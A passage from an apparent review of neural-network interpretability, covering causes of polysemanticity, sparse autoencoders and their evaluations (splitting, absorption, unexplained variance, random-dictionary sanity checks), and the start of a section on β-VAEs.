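A reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features with opposite signs on one neuron were sometimes active at once, they would cancel, and training would favour separating them. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would then drop sharply, perhaps to zero. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test how the frequency of co-occurrence affects the result. The objection is a good one, because with spare neurons even rare cancellations favour separation.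 It is unclear how quickly training would respond to such a weak pressure.

The L1 penalty is also unusual in modern networks, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge. Here it makes the neurons a privileged basis, since this hidden layer has no activation function to do so. But other pressures can have a similar effect. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same idea, noise in the neurons also led to incidental polysemanticity.

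The starting point of training also matters in other toy networks. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes networks whose neurons started training with offsets that were negative on average, with no change to the training objective. These networks reached a lower loss than the best network trained with an L1 penalty, and their neurons were about as monosemantic.

Incidental polysemanticity explains why a neuron can respond to several features. It doesn't explain why a feature is spread across many neurons, because in this model each feature ends up on a single neuron, which other features may share.

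### Copies that survive noise and dropout

Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off a fraction of the neurons at each step. If a feature is stored on one neuron and the dropout rate is 50%, the next layer loses the feature half the time. With three copies on separate neurons, it loses the feature only one time in eight.

Copying a feature across neurons spreads it out but leaves each neuron with a single meaning. Mixing features can protect against losing a neuron just as well, with fewer neurons. Suppose three neurons store *A*, *B* and *A* + *B*, so the third is polysemantic. If any one neuron is missing, the other two are enough to recover both features, provided the reader knows which one is missing. For example, if *A* is 2 and *B* is 1, the activations are 2, 1 and 3, and if the first neuron drops out, *A* is 3 − 1. Two copies of each feature would need four neurons for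 the same protection.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much this protection is worth over many layers. If a layer can carry an amount of information *C* and each of *N* layers drops a fraction *D* of its neurons, a code without redundancy retains about

*C*(1 − *D*)^*N*

A good error-correcting code can instead carry about *C*(1 − *D*) through all the layers. With 20% dropout and ten layers, that is 80% of *C*, compared with 11% without redundancy.

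To look for such codes, they trained an image autoencoder at different dropout rates and measured how much of the variance in its activations lay along each direction. In a highly redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variance, because neurons that carry the same information rise and fall together. Higher dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions. In the middle and late layers, the variance also fell off in a step-like pattern, which is typical of error-correcting codes.

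This is good evidence that dropout makes a layer's activity more redundant, but weaker evidence about polysemantic neurons, because the measurement doesn't identify features and plain duplication would also concentrate the variance. Marshall and Kirchner also examined a large language model, where the variance fell off slowly at every depth. By their reasoning, this means the model's activity has little redundancy, so protection against noise may explain less of the spreading there.

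Redundancy and superposition compete for the same neurons, because a network that uses three neurons for one feature has fewer left for others. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found signs of this competition in small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. The networks had to determine whether certain groups of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones.

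They estimated the number of features by fitting a sparse autoencoder. They then calculated each learned direction's share *pᵢ* of the total activation and combined the shares into an effective number of features,

*F* = e^*H*, where *H* = −(*p₁* log *p₁* + *p₂* log *p₂* + …)

Four directions with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one direction has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6.

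Increasing dropout reduced *F* by up to 50%, with the sharpest drops in the narrowest networks. Bereska and colleagues, who describe the finding as exploratory, suggest that redundant copies used up the available neurons, so the networks discarded features that were less essential. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less.

Noise can concentrate features instead of spreading them out. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training networks to handle random noise produced neurons that fired rarely and specialised. Whether noise encourages a network to copy features or concentrate them presumably depends on what the noise disturbs and how the network can compensate.

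### Mixtures that help the next layer

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. Mixed selectivity can be useful even when a brain area has plenty of neurons to represent each variable separately.

Suppose an animal sees a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). It gets a reward for a green square or a blue diamond, but not for the other two combinations. This rule is the exclusive-or of "green" (*A*) and "diamond" (*B*).

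| Stimulus | *A* | *B* | Linear mixture, *A* + *B* | Nonlinear mixture, *A* × *B* | Reward, *A* + *B* − 2(*A* × *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green diamond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of *A* and *B* with a threshold can predict the reward. Adding a neuron for *A* + *B* doesn't help, because the four patterns still lie in a plane. Adding a neuron for *A* × *B* moves the green diamond out of the plane, so a weighted sum with a threshold can then predict the reward. Of the 16 ways to divide four stimuli into rewarded and unrewarded, a linear readout can produce 14 with only the two pure neurons and all 16 with the nonlinear neuron added.

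Rigotti and colleagues studied this effect in 2013 in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that activity patterns have more dimensions when neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when they respond to single conditions or linear mixtures. The number of possible linear classifications grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the recorded patterns reached the maximum estimated number of dimensions, while a simulated population of pure neurons with the same noise did not. Rigotti and colleagues had to enlarge the recorded population by resampling its neurons to reach that maximum.

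The benefit may extend beyond linear readouts. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues on theoretical grounds that nonlinear mixtures also make a code more reliable, regardless of the task or decoder.

A mixture of features can be useful even if it didn't arise for that reason. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the readout learns. About 99.9% of its 1,000 neurons had mixed selectivity. We should therefore expect random connections to produce mixing, just as random ReLU layers make the AND of any two features readable without training.

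Learning can even reduce the number of dimensions. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the activity of 376 neurons recorded in two macaques had fewer dimensions after the animals learned a colour-and-shape task with an exclusive-or rule like the one above. Having many dimensions is probably most useful when an animal has to handle several tasks or a new one, because a brain that needs only one classification has no use for the other 15.

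### When mixing makes the original features harder to read

Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Suppose two neurons report *A* and *B* directly, each with independent noise of variance 1. An estimate of *A* from the first neuron then has an error variance of 1. Now suppose the neurons report averages instead:

*r₁* = 0.75*A* + 0.25*B* + noise

*r₂* = 0.25*A* + 0.75*B* + noise

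The combination that recovers *A* is 1.5*r₁* − 0.5*r₂*. It also combines the noise, for an error variance of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5.

Orhan and Ma (2015) analysed neurons whose responses average the effects of two stimuli. Shi and colleagues report that, in this analysis, mixing made recovery of the stimuli less accurate, and that in numerical comparisons it reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' responsiveness or doubling their variability relative to their average response.

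Orhan and Ma's result doesn't conflict with that of Rigotti and colleagues, because recovering colour and shape is a different task from classifying their combinations. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that need some function of the stimuli rather than each stimulus separately.

The error that mixing adds also depends on how the neurons mix. Orhan and Ma allowed only positive mixing weights, but artificial networks can also use negative ones. A 45° rotation, for example, stores (*A* − *B*)/√2 and (*A* + *B*)/√2, and the error variance for *A* stays at 1. Orhan and Ma also considered only unbiased or linear estimators. This excludes a ReLU with a negative offset, which removes small interference in the toy models of superposition. Their analysis is a good reason not to assume that mixing adds no error, but it doesn't measure how much error mixing adds in a language model.

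### Features that need several dimensions

Some features can't fit on one neuron however many neurons are available. The days of the week, for example, fit on a circle but not on a line, which would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. On the circle, day *k* has the coordinates

(cos(360° × *k*/7), sin(360° × *k*/7))

Moving from any day to the next is then a rotation by about 51°, so a single matrix can do it. Applying that matrix three times gives the day three days later.

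A neuron that takes a weighted sum of these coordinates responds most strongly to one point on the circle and less to points further away. After a ReLU, it is active for three or four of the seven days. It may seem to mix several features, although it represents part of just one.

Engels and colleagues reported circles of this kind in language models in 2024. Ivanov and colleagues list related findings from 2025, including helices in models that solve modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, represents species on a curved surface, arranged by evolutionary relationship.

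In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers and examined its activations as it predicted the next one. As they varied the mean of the numbers, the activations traced a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from one mean to another changed the model's predicted mean but also increased its predicted spread. Moving them along the curve changed the predicted mean and left the spread nearly constant. The shape of the curve therefore affects the model's output, not just what a probe can read.

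Shi and colleagues caution that such findings don't establish how common these representations are, because researchers have mostly looked for them in features with an obvious order or cycle, where a curve is most likely.

### Features that often occur together

Overlap between related features can help a network reconstruct them. Prieto and colleagues studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* using an autoencoder for real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, so the researchers know every feature and how often any two occur together, which isn't possible for a language model.

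The reading for feature *i*, before any offset or ReLU, is

(*wᵢ*·*wᵢ*)*fᵢ* + the sum of (*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*)*fⱼ* over the other features

If "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together, both could use the same direction with a length of √½. Each word's reading would then get ½ from the word itself and ½ from the other word's interference, for a total of exactly 1.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1, compared with 2 for two separate directions of length 1. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, therefore favours the shared direction even if the layer has a spare dimension.

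Real words don't always appear together. When only "Christmas" is present, the shared direction gives both words a reading of ½. A negative offset and a ReLU can remove some of these false readings, so a network can use helpful interference and filter out the rest.

Prieto and colleagues showed how the balance changes with width by training autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it switched to pairs of opposite directions. With 12, it gave every feature its own direction and the circle disappeared.

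On the Wikipedia data, an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions placed the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to appear with. "December" therefore helps reconstruct "Christmas", but if all 12 months are present, their contributions cancel. Related words also formed clusters in an autoencoder with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned with added weight decay.

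Even with 1,000 dimensions, the Wikipedia experiments had far fewer dimensions than words (10,000), so they don't show that correlated features share directions when there is room for all of them. According to the weight decay argument, features can share directions even then, at least when the correlations are very strong.

Correlated features can also merge so completely that the network can no longer distinguish them, as sometimes happened in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs to the data. In the text they used, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, so the network can keep those patterns and still tell most words apart. In the earlier experiments, the differences between correlated features accounted for too much of the variation to fit in the layer.

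### Telling the causes apart

The causes lead to different predictions about how features overlap and what happens when a layer gets wider.

| Cause | Typical arrangement | Effect of adding neurons | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Perpendicular directions that each cross many neurons | None | An activation function reduces the spreading |
| Superposition | Overlapping directions for more features than dimensions | Removes the need to share once neurons match features | Sparser features share more |
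| Chance at the start of training | Two features on one neuron with opposite signs | Sharing falls slowly, in proportion to 1/*m* | Different starting weights pair different features |
| Redundancy | One feature on several neurons | Makes room for more copies | Dropout increases the spreading |
| Nonlinear mixing | Neurons that respond to combinations of features | Makes more combinations readable | The response to two features together is not the sum of the separate responses |
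| Features with several dimensions | One feature along a circle or curve | None | Neighbouring values have similar activations |
| Correlation | Related features along similar directions | Sharing fades, unless weight decay preserves it | Overlap matches how often features occur together |

Some of these predictions have support in small networks. One is that superposition requires features that are absent from most inputs. Bereska and colleagues compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which the same features are probably active on nearly every input. The effective number of features never rose above the number of dimensions. When they compressed the networks further, performance collapsed instead.

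Large language models are harder to test because several causes can operate at once. A wider model has more room for rare features, fewer accidental collisions and more space for copies of the same feature, so if polysemanticity falls as width increases, the drop could come from any of these.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, treats rotation, redundancy and superposition as competing explanations and adopts superposition as its working hypothesis. This is reasonable for models that probably have far more features than neurons, but Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether researchers can tell from the finished weights alone if features share neurons by accident or by necessity, or whether they would also need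 a record of training.

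## Sparse dictionaries that unmix a trained network

Unlike a probe, which can find only features that someone has named and labelled, dictionary learning needs no labels. Given a large collection of activation vectors, it searches for a set of directions (the dictionary) that can rebuild each vector from only a few of those directions. If a network stores its features in superposition and few are active on any input, the learned directions may match the ones the network uses to represent its features.

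### Image patches and word senses

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for patterns that could rebuild small patches of nature photographs using only a few patterns per patch. Their algorithm learned short edges and stripes, each with its own position, angle and width. These resembled the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex. This technique, called sparse coding, can use more patterns than a patch has pixels, because each patch needs only a few of them. Barez and colleagues trace today's dictionaries for neural networks directly to this work.

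Sanjeev Arora and co-authors applied sparse coding to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm assigns to words based on the words that appear near them. "Tie" gets one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), they argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if they were separate words. Infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to the same sum, so the vector for "tie" alone doesn't reveal its parts. But other words, such as "trousers", share the clothing part, so they fitted about 2,000 directions to the whole vocabulary at once, allowing at most five per word. The directions for "tie" included one close to other clothing words and one close to words about sports results.

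### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Classical sparse coding runs a separate search for every input, which is slow for billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a small network to do the job in one pass. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a long list of latent values, most of them zero. Its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of *h*:

*zᵢ* = ReLU(*uᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ*)

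*ĥ* = *z₁*·*d₁* + *z₂*·*d₂* + … + *c*

Latent *i* reads the activation along *uᵢ* and writes along the dictionary direction *dᵢ*, while *bᵢ* and *c* are offsets.

In a small example, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three latents. A French text that mentions a dog produces the activation vector (2.4, 0.8), with the French feature at strength 3 and the dog feature at strength 1. Every *bᵢ* is −0.2, and *c* is zero.

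| Latent | Encoder weights *uᵢ* | *uᵢ*·*h* | *zᵢ*, after offset and ReLU | Dictionary direction *dᵢ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0.75) | 3 | 2.8 | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0.8 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Question | (0, −1.25) | −1 | 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The decoder adds 2.8 × (1, 0) to 0.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.32, 0.64). The squared error is 0.08² + 0.16² = 0.032.

Training lowers the average of the squared error plus a sparsity penalty:

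|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*z₁* + *z₂* + …)

With *λ* = 0.1, the loss here is 0.032 + 0.36 = 0.392. Without the offsets, the latents would be exactly 3 and 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be higher, at 0.4. The penalty therefore biases the SAE toward underestimating features, which is called shrinkage. Training could also reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the dictionary directions longer, so designers either fix the directions' length at 1 or multiply each latent by its direction's length in the penalty.

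Several later designs avoid shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest readings. In the example, *k* = 2 keeps both the 3 and the 1 and rebuilds the vector exactly, while *k* = 1 keeps only the 3, for French, and leaves a squared error of 1. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

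Large SAEs also have latents that never activate. Shi and colleagues report that these dead latents made up as much as 90% of some wide SAEs. Gao and colleagues reduced this share by training the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, and by using a better initialisation. Only 7% of latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

The names in the table are only for convenience. A real SAE's latents are identified only by number, and a person or another model has to work out what each one responds to.

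### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two studies from 2023 established the method for language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied it to a one-layer transformer, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to small open models. The studies found latents for things such as DNA sequences, Arabic script and legal language. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model in commercial use.

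In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of March 2024. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

| Latents | Share that were dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
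| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested interpretability in two ways. In the first, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activating texts for each of four hand-picked latents, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the latent's description). Texts that activated a latent strongly nearly always matched its description, but those that activated it weakly often didn't. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The second test compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons, which is better evidence because nobody chose the examples. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were considerably better for latents. Most latents were also not copies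 of neurons, since 82% had no neuron in any earlier layer with a correlation above 0.3.

One latent activated on errors in code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at three times its maximum natural value, the model produced an error message for correct code. Fixing it at a strongly negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

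These experiments show that the chosen directions affect behaviour in the expected way. But the researchers selected the examples and tuned the steering strengths by hand, and steering at several times the natural maximum may have effects that ordinary activations don't.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. The model could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest SAE. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent if it appeared in the training text about once per *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

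Later in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Its developers warned that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million distinct features.

Much of the later work uses dictionaries to trace computations instead of cataloguing features. Transcoders, for example, have sparse latents like an SAE's but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Anthropic used them to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and the researchers judged that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Circuits made of ordinary neurons can now be about as small as those made of dictionary latents, so dictionaries have lost one of their advantages for tracing.

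### Dictionaries and probes on the same job

If SAE latents are close to a model's real features, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods on raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

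They tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the five methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder.

| Difficulty | Range tested | Average result for SAE probes |
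|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | No gain from adding them |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No gain from adding them |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight tasks, with changes such as translation | Worse than logistic regression |

A latent can be narrower than its description. One latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

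Anthropic researchers had earlier taken each latent's maximum over the whole text and reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks won by SAE probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline that could also use every token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

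The best result for SAEs came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, where a panel of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the panel's judgments much more often than a logistic regression did, probably because the regression had learned from the faulty labels, while the latent's direction was learned without them. But logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset had bad labels.

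Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published similar negative results in March 2025. Their task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

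Supervised methods also did better than SAEs in two other comparisons. Shi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues tested 500 named concepts and found that five supervised methods detected them better than SAE latents did. Shi and colleagues also describe SAEs trained on a chess-playing transformer, where the researchers knew the true state of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, and linear probes scored 0.98. SAEs trained on a version of the transformer with random weights scored 0.01, so the best SAEs had clearly picked up something the transformer learned.

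Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Every comparison above starts with labels for a known concept, and a supervised probe can use those labels directly. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to label. In earlier work, the same group trained SAEs on representations of texts such as news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses to test on new data.

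This reply fits the evidence well and lowers the standard for SAEs, because a latent that suggests a good hypothesis is useful even if it doesn't match any feature of the network. Kantamneni and colleagues add that probing is an imperfect test of whether latents are real features, because even a perfect dictionary might help a probe only slightly.

### Splitting and absorption

The single San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude dictionary became 11 more specific latents in the largest, an example of feature splitting. Splitting may reflect real distinctions in the model, but an SAE's training objective can favour it even when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. For most penalty strengths they tried, a dictionary of 1,000 random points from the clusters had a lower training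 loss than the best dictionary with two latents. They also found that GPT-2 small's representation of which of two positions a name occupied was spread over at least ten latents, with no obvious difference in meaning between them.

Absorption causes a latent to stay inactive on some inputs that have its feature. Chanin and colleagues studied it in Gemma 2 2B with latents for a word's first letter. One latent activated on words that begin with S, but not on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", indicated the first letter instead.

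Suppose the model stores "begins with S" along *w₁* and "is the word short" along *w₂*, two perpendicular directions of length 1. The vector for "short" is then *w₁* + *w₂*, and for other S-words it is *w₁*. An SAE can represent this in two ways:

| | Active latents for "sun" | Active latents for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dictionary | S-word | S-word and "short" | 2 |
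| Absorbing dictionary | S-word | "short", with direction *w₁* + *w₂* | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, so they differ only in their penalty, which is lower for the wrong one. Even if the penalty takes the length of each direction into account, it is only √2, or about 1.41, with absorption. Absorption can therefore occur without superposition, because "short" never occurs without its first letter.

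The texts that activate the S-word latent most strongly don't reveal the gap, since they all contain S-words. Chanin and colleagues exposed it by switching off individual latents. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's preference for S as the word's first letter by more than 6 logits (units of log-odds), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Such gaps matter when monitoring a model with a general latent for, say, dangerous chemicals, because they could fall on the most specific and important cases.

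Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. Specialised latents elsewhere therefore can't substitute for the general latents in that part. In Gemma 2 2B, this cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. Making the dictionary smaller doesn't solve the problem, because an SAE with too few latents tends to merge features that often occur together.

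### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction always misses part of the activation, which researchers call dark matter. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained share of variance in Gemma 2 9B for dictionaries with *n* latents:

0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^(−0.317)

This gives 22% for a million latents and never falls below 18.6%, though that lower limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes they measured. They could also predict the size of the error quite accurately from the activation itself, and large SAEs did poorly on mostly the same contexts as small ones, so the error is systematic. It may come from rare features, features that are active on most inputs, or features with several dimensions, none of which a sparse list of single directions represents well.

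The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also has an outsized effect on the model's predictions. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) replaced the activations in a three-billion-parameter model with an SAE's reconstructions. This disturbed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size. Claflin then added a component that could combine latents, partly by multiplying them in pairs, and trained it together with the SAE. Reconstruction error fell by 41.3%, and the disturbance to the predictions fell by about half. Claflin takes this as evidence that networks encode interactions between features. But the component's linear part, which doesn't multiply latents, achieved nearly all of the reduction in disturbance, so most of that gain may come from extra capacity.

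### Different seeds and random directions

If SAEs found a network's real features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 3,072 latents on GPT-2 small and found that 94% of the latents in one had a close match in another. Paulo and Belrose compared much larger SAEs, with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and found that only about 30% of latents were shared. The studies also used different criteria for a match, so the number of latents may not explain the whole difference.

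Work by Gerasimov and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, suggests that the disagreement is less serious than these figures imply. The latents that reappeared in every run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of wording, and as a group they covered similar subspaces in each run. Similarly, two people could draw different pairs of perpendicular arrows on the same sheet of paper, and a description of one person's arrow wouldn't apply to the other's.

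Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, posed a more basic challenge by testing SAEs that could barely learn their directions. One version kept the decoder's random starting directions fixed. Another let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A third froze the encoder instead. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token.

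| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its initial values.

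These results are strong evidence against treating such scores as proof that an SAE has found real features. A dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions will contain some that happen to correlate with almost any concept.

The SAE with a nearly fixed decoder could still learn a lot, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This SAE's encoder was also free to learn. The SAE with a fully frozen decoder is the stricter test, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Across the layers and models tested, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better one-latent probes in 21 and better editing in 20.

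Other tests show a larger gap between trained and random dictionaries. Makelov and colleagues found that a frozen decoder did much worse than a trained one at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2 small. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and average sparsity on tasks such as matching equivalent terms in two medical vocabularies. The trained SAE did much better, and the random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to representations of satellite data, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance in one dataset unexplained, compared with 47% for a frozen decoder.

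So SAEs do learn something about a network through training, but several popular scores hardly measure it. Some scores have other faults. For a 2026 audit of a widely used benchmark, Chanin built an ideal dictionary from the exact directions and values of known, artificial features. One measure ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

### When the true directions can be recovered

Artificial data also allows a direct test of whether SAEs recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. This is a hard test, close to the limits from compressed sensing. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE matched 99.9%, so the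 data contained enough information to find them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK matched 43% and three other designs matched 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features.

Sparsity makes it possible in principle to recover the features' directions. If every input had one active feature, the activation vectors would lie along rays from the origin, each in the direction of one feature. With two active features per input, the vectors would lie on flat sheets, and a feature's direction would be the line where all the sheets that involve it meet. If every feature were always active, with values that follow a bell curve, the vectors would form a smooth cloud and many dictionaries would fit equally well.

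*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the features, even when there are more features than dimensions, if each input contains only a few features and their directions are nearly perpendicular, among other requirements. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the true features are an optimal solution for an SAE with enough latents if almost no input contains more than one feature and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2*d* directions in *d* dimensions can meet the last condition, so the theorem covers far fewer features than a layer could store in superposition.

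Some ambiguities remain no matter how much data there is. An SAE can't recover the order of the features, which is harmless. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Absorption comes from the milder case where one feature never occurs without the other.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses disagreement between seeds by working out when two trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary. Its modified SAE lets latents take negative values and penalises dictionaries in which small groups of directions overlap too much. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true features but doesn't guarantee it, because two SAEs can learn the same wrong dictionary. For example, the sparsity penalty favours the absorbing dictionary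 for "short" whatever the starting weights.

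## Networks trained to keep features apart

A dictionary is meant to separate features after a network has mixed them, but several different dictionaries can fit the same activations. Researchers have instead tried training the network so that its own coordinates are easier to read. They have done this by changing the training objective, changing the activation function, or restricting which weights the network can use.

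### The β-VAE

The oldest of these efforts aims at disentangled representations, with one coordinate per factor, such as an object's size. Most of this work uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each coordinate, a VAE's encoder turns an image into a mean *μ* and a noise level *σ*. The network draws a random value with that mean and spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the β-VAE, which minimises

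reconstruction error + *β* × KL

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. For one coordinate it is

½(*μ*² + *σ*² − log *σ*² − 1)

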